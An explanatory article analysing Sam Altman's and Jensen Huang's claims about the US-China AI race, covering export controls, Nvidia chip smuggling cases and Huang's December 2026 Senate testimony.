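On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since 2019. The larger could run on a single data-centre chip and the smaller on a good laptop. Altman told reporters later that month that if OpenAI hadn't released them, "the world was gonna be mostly built on Chinese open source models". Buntz reported that Altman named DeepSeek and Kimi as examples.

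Altman was concerned about which models developers build on. A company that downloads a model, trains it further on its own data and writes software around it has reasons to stay with that family of models. If the model is Chinese, OpenAI may lose the customer without competing on quality. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, described the release as an attempt to keep developers inside OpenAI's ecosystem.

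gpt-oss gave those developers an American option but didn't win back the lead. In December 2026 the best open-weight model was still Chinese.

### What Altman has said since the summer of 2026

Shortly before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Altman called for a deal with China. He told Fortune on 11 September that the two presidents "would get the Nobel Peace Prize together" if they agreed on limits to the risks each side would take. Ma (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize* that Altman wanted common rules on testing and monitoring before any developer went further. The two countries or an international body would check that nobody broke the rules or got far ahead. He thought the agreement could fit on one page.

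The next day Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and Altman backed it within hours, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both governments rejected the idea. In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026), Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA said the two sides hadn't yet settled basic questions such as which models to test and how. At the summit the presidents agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

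Altman told Politico that OpenAI was still clearly ahead of its Chinese counterparts, though he found it hard to say by how many months. He was sure that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best internal model. These remarks come from *Sam Altman专访* (2026), Huxiu's condensed Chinese translation of the interview, published on 14 October.

That is a bigger lead than Altman described to the Senate, but he was also comparing different things. In 2025 he was talking about American and Chinese models in general, and in 2026 about models that the public couldn't use. At the time, OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed an internal alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Published measurements of the gap leave such models out. Altman knows what OpenAI has, but he didn't explain how he knew what Chinese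 companies had internally, and outsiders can't check either side of the comparison.

Both of Altman's descriptions also suited what OpenAI wanted when he gave them. At the Senate hearing he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and for more chips, energy and supercomputers. A narrow lead made those requests urgent. In 2023 he had instead asked Congress for a new agency to license powerful models. By October 2026 he was supporting a slowdown, which is easier to defend if the US is well ahead. OpenAI had also promised to spend about $750 billion on computing infrastructure by 2030 and had put off its stock market listing until 2027, so it needed investors to believe in its lead. None of this makes either statement false. The independent estimates from 2025 also showed a short lead, and OpenAI's models have improved a great deal since then.

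He doubted export controls in both periods. He told Politico that the rules treat chips like centrifuges for enriching uranium, even though a company can train a model in one country and send the weights to another over a cable. This was a fair criticism of rules that covered only shipments to China, but the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres addresses much of it. His argument is also in tension with his earlier point about inference, because a company that receives the weights still needs chips to run the model for millions of users.

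Later that month Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models as much as nine months behind. That would be evidence against Altman's instinct. OpenAI also has its own interest in rules on where advanced chips can go, because they could complicate the data centres it is building abroad, including in India.

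## Why did Jensen Huang say China could win the AI race?

Huang was warning that the US could lose through bad policy, not saying that China already had better AI. On 5 November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race", but within hours he said China was "nanoseconds behind" the US. Four weeks later he estimated that the best American models were about six months ahead.

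### The forecast and the correction

Huang spoke to the paper on the sidelines of its Future of AI Summit in London. He said Chinese energy subsidies made it cheaper for local companies to run Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China 'Will Win' AI Race With US*. "Power is free," he said. A less energy-efficient chip is less of a handicap when the government pays much of the electricity bill. He contrasted this with the US, where states were considering rules that could add up to "50 new regulations", and he complained of Western "cynicism" about AI.

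*Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) also lists export restrictions among Huang's reasons. President Trump had met President Xi the week before and kept the ban on selling China Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Nvidia released the second statement the same day. In it, Huang said, "As I have long said, China is nanoseconds behind America in AI," and called an American victory "vital". Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks* treated this as a retreat, but the two statements can both be true. The first is a forecast and the second describes the present, and a country that is slightly behind can still be on course to win. Huang did take back the certainty of his forecast, since urging the US to win implies that it still can.

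A week earlier, at an Nvidia conference in Washington, Huang had said the US could lose but was "well ahead today", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*. In April 2025 he had called China "right behind" in models, in what he described as a "long-term, infinite race". No measurement of the gap changed enough in a week to explain the shift from "well ahead" to "nanoseconds". Quartz noted that Huang had often used the nanoseconds line to argue that Nvidia should be allowed to sell in China, and the line is better read as part of that argument than as an estimate.

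### Who is ahead on each layer

Huang gave a much more careful answer on 3 December 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (CSIS, 2025), he said the November headline had left out his explanation, then divided AI into five layers and compared the US and China on each.

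| Layer | Whom Huang put ahead | What he said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | China | It has twice as much as the US and is still growing fast, while American supply is flat |
| Chips | US | "Generations ahead", but China is good at manufacturing |
| Infrastructure | China | An American data centre takes about three years to build, and China builds much faster |
| Models | US on the best models, China on open-source ones | The US is about six months ahead at the frontier, and China is "way ahead" on open source |
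| Applications | Neither, but the US risks falling behind | About 80% of Chinese people would say AI will do more good than harm, and Americans would say the reverse |

Huang's estimate that Chinese models were six months behind matches Hassabis's and is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months up to the end of 2025. He was also right that China led on open models, and it still did a year later. He agreed on energy and construction with Altman, who had said in August that China could probably build inference capacity faster.

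Huang defines winning by the applications layer, saying that whoever applies the technology "first and most" wins. He gave the example of electricity, which he said Britain invented but the US adopted faster. By that standard, China could win without having the best model.

Huang's evidence is weakest for the application layer. He gave rough figures for what people think of AI, but not for how much they use it. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the rate of American ones, according to Jeffrey Ding, which suggests that Chinese companies may be slower to adopt AI despite the public's enthusiasm.

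In August 2025 Huang said about half of the world's AI researchers were in China. At CSIS he said that half of them "are Chinese", which is a different claim, because many Chinese researchers work for American companies. Those researchers help the United States in the race, so they shouldn't be counted as a Chinese advantage. He also said that China had nine of the world's ten best science and technology universities and published 70% of the previous year's AI patents, but he gave no source for either figure.

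### The argument that export controls backfire

For Huang, the layer most at risk from American policy is his own. On an earnings call in May 2025 he said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad". He gave the fullest version of this argument in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argued the other side. It runs as follows:

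1. Export controls shut Nvidia out of China, the world's second-largest computing market.
2. Chinese companies buy Chinese chips instead, which gives Huawei and its rivals the money and scale to improve.
3. Chinese developers design their models for those chips. Because the models are open, they spread to India, the Middle East and Africa, where they run best on Chinese hardware.

Huang thinks the US already made this mistake in telecoms. Huawei built its 5G business on about a billion phone users in China, then exported its equipment across the developing world.

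By late 2025 Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, which he told Patel had been very large, had fallen to zero. US and Chinese restrictions both contributed, and Huang joked at CSIS that Nvidia might be the first company in history that both sides had banned. Washington lifted its ban on some chips in July 2025, but Beijing then announced a security review of Nvidia's products and shut the company out, Quartz reported.

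In May 2026, after Trump had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, about ten Chinese firms reportedly had clearance to buy them but none had received any, according to Digital Citizen's *Nvidia CEO urges Supermicro to tighten compliance*.

Beijing may have turned against Nvidia because the controls showed how risky it was to depend on an American supplier. That would support Huang's account of what has happened so far, but it would weaken his case for loosening the rules now, since Beijing might not let Chinese companies buy from Nvidia again. He told Patel that the damage had already happened, but that it was "not too late".

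Huang argued that the controls had helped Huawei, noting that it had just had a record year and shipped "millions" of chips, and that several Chinese chip companies had gone public. He told CSIS that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the industry elsewhere grew 20–30%, and that at those rates it "doesn't take long to catch up".

Huawei would need quite a long time to catch up with Nvidia. The analysis that Anthropic cited puts Huawei's 2026 output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei's output doubled every year and Nvidia's grew by 25%, Huawei would gain on Nvidia by a factor of 1.6 a year (2 / 1.25) and close the 25-fold gap in about seven years. Nvidia is also growing much faster than the industry as a whole, so the same analysis projects Huawei's output to fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027.

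Chip counts also overstate Huawei's computing power. Patel said that Huawei's 910C had between a third and a half of the H200's performance, and cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the US. Huang answered that Chinese companies use more chips, which they can do because they have plenty of electricity. He also said that chips made with China's older 7-nanometre process are roughly as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation, which companies had used to train most of today's models.

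Some of Huang's own figures weaken his argument. He said that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, was 50 times as good, although its transistors were only about 75% better. He meant that design matters more than the manufacturing process, so Huawei could make up for its older factories. But until Huawei matches Nvidia's designs, a Chinese lab with Hopper-class chips would need roughly 50 times as many as a lab with Blackwell chips to do the same work. Huang also said that the US had 100 times as much computing power as anywhere else, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that China has plenty.

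He added that China has empty data centres already connected to power. If so, China mainly lacks chips, and selling it more of them would quickly increase its computing power.

Patel and Huang disagreed about whether developers would be stuck with Chinese chips. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and that buying Teslas and iPhones hadn't tied China to American cars or phones. Huang replied that computing is different. Moving a model to another kind of chip takes a lot of work, and chip designs such as x86, which most PCs use, have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them.

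Both have a point. A company as large as Anthropic can pay engineers to adapt its models, while a small firm in India or Kenya will probably use whatever works straight away. But Huawei can't become the standard abroad without chips to export, and it doesn't yet make enough for China. So the last step of Huang's argument depends on the growth that he probably overestimates.

### What would more chips do for Chinese labs?

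Patel thought Huang was contradicting himself by saying both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were better and that China would do just as well without them. Huang said customers with no better choice take the only one they have. That explains why Huawei's sales are rising, but it also implies that Chinese labs are worse off without Nvidia. Huang at first said Nvidia's chips were better mainly because they were easier to program, then conceded the larger point, saying "of course we're going to send them compute".

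Much of the disagreement is about time. Selling chips would give Chinese labs more computing power immediately, while making them dependent on American technology might benefit the US over many years. If AI becomes decisive by 2030, as Amodei expects, the labs' immediate gain matters more. Huang's "infinite race" has no such deadline. When Patel mentioned "these few critical years", Huang asked which years he meant.

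Patel and Huang argued about Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had just withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Patel said America's lead in computing power had let Anthropic build such a model first and give American companies time to fix their software. Huang said Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power that was abundantly available in China, and that the way to prevent attacks was for American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other.

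Six months later, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight Chinese model was six to seven months behind American models at hacking, roughly where they had been that spring. This is consistent with both Huang's claim that China has enough computing power to reach that level and Patel's claim that China gets there later. Half a year is still useful time for fixing software.

Huang also told CSIS that keeping Nvidia out of China was supposed to set back the country's AI industry and "absolutely" had not. Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones, but DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips and other labs have rented them abroad, so their success doesn't show that Chinese chips can replace American chips. DeepSeek's founder has called the chip embargo his company's main problem.

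Officials who favour tighter controls draw the opposite conclusion from the small gap. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that America's lead was "not irreversible" and that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping it. Amodei has compared selling China chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Huang called the comparison "lunacy" and said China could make such chips itself.

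Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion a year, and every version of his argument concludes that Nvidia should be able to sell there. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and Altman, who buys chips instead of selling them, also doubts that export controls work. But Huang's layer-by-layer rankings of the two countries have been more reliable than his predictions about what will happen if Nvidia can't sell in China.

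### What Huang said about smuggling

For more than a year, Huang denied that there was any sign of chips being diverted to China. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he said in Taipei in May 2025, according to Fortune. He argued that the latest systems weighed nearly two tons and were too big to smuggle easily. At CSIS that December, he joked that he "would love to see" the smuggling people sometimes talked about, since a smuggler would need enough chips to fill a football field.

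Five days after the CSIS event, the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a major smuggling network linked to China. The Senate Banking Committee later published a document contrasting Huang's denials with this case and a larger one. In the larger case, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two others in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. According to The Next Web (2026), prosecutors say the group sent the servers through a front company in Southeast Asia, swapped serial numbers with heat guns and set up dummy servers to fool auditors. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

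If the charges are true, the systems' weight did little to stop smugglers, who shipped servers as ordinary freight and lied about where they were going. The quantity would also be large enough to matter, since $2.5 billion would buy up to 125,000 chips at the price Amodei estimated for DeepSeek's, about $1 billion for 50,000.

Huang's position changed gradually. In May 2026 he urged Supermicro to improve its compliance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO urges company to fix export control compliance*. By June he was arguing that smuggled systems wouldn't work at scale because Nvidia would refuse to support or repair them, which is a weaker claim than saying nobody had smuggled any.

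### The Senate hearing of December 2026

Jensen Huang told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China "is going to win the AI race", citing its lower energy costs and looser regulation. He said Chinese energy subsidies made it cheaper for local companies to run domestic AI chips, while new state rules on AI could hold back the US. Nvidia later released a softer statement in which Huang said China was "nanoseconds behind America" and that the US should win by "racing ahead and winning developers worldwide". Nvidia has a commercial interest in this debate because US export controls limit its chip sales to China, and Huang has argued for loosening them.

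On 1 December, in remarks prepared for House members, Huang repeated that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. He accepted that national security required some limits and said American companies should "compete — and win" within them.

Two days later he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, set out three principles:

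- The world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology.
- The US should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.
- Open models are important to America's freedom to innovate, and they help researchers examine AI and make it safer.

The first principle is his argument for selling abroad, and the second is the limit he accepts on those sales. The written statement said that America "must win" and that Nvidia was determined to help keep it in the lead, which implies that he still thinks the US is ahead. He had dropped the forecast that China would win, though the statement didn't estimate how far behind China was.

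The committee was more interested in smuggling. Huang told its chairman, Tim Scott, that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to companies that build them into computers (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*). He still had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers didn't send them to China (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*).

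In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that Huang had "repeatedly lied to the American people" and to his investors to justify selling to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). When she challenged his past statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion, he answered, "It was not a lie", and said he had believed that Megaspeed wasn't diverting chips.

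That answer covers only one customer, while his denial in May 2025 covered everyone. It is also hard to reconcile with what he told Senator Mike Rounds about Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a large customer, in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that the company didn't want them to look inside some of the boxes. Huang joked about smuggling at CSIS six months later.

None of this proves Huang lied. Nvidia says the chips it found on visits to Megaspeed's sites matched what it had shipped, and a suspicion about some boxes isn't evidence that they went to China. But Huang had much less reason for confidence than he showed, and he kept publicly dismissing the idea that chips were reaching China when he could have said he didn't know.

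Huang was more cautious under oath. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked him about reports that Blackwell chips had reached China, and whether Megaspeed's affiliates had sent any there. Huang said Nvidia was learning about the affiliates from the press and had reached no conclusions about the chips, according to a partial transcript (*An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, Decoding Fox News, 2026).

His admission also weakens his argument about export controls. If Chinese labs have been training models on smuggled Nvidia chips, those chips produced part of the progress he attributes to China's own computing power. And if smugglers can get around the controls, the controls have held China back less than their supporters hoped, and China has had to rely on Huawei less than Huang says.
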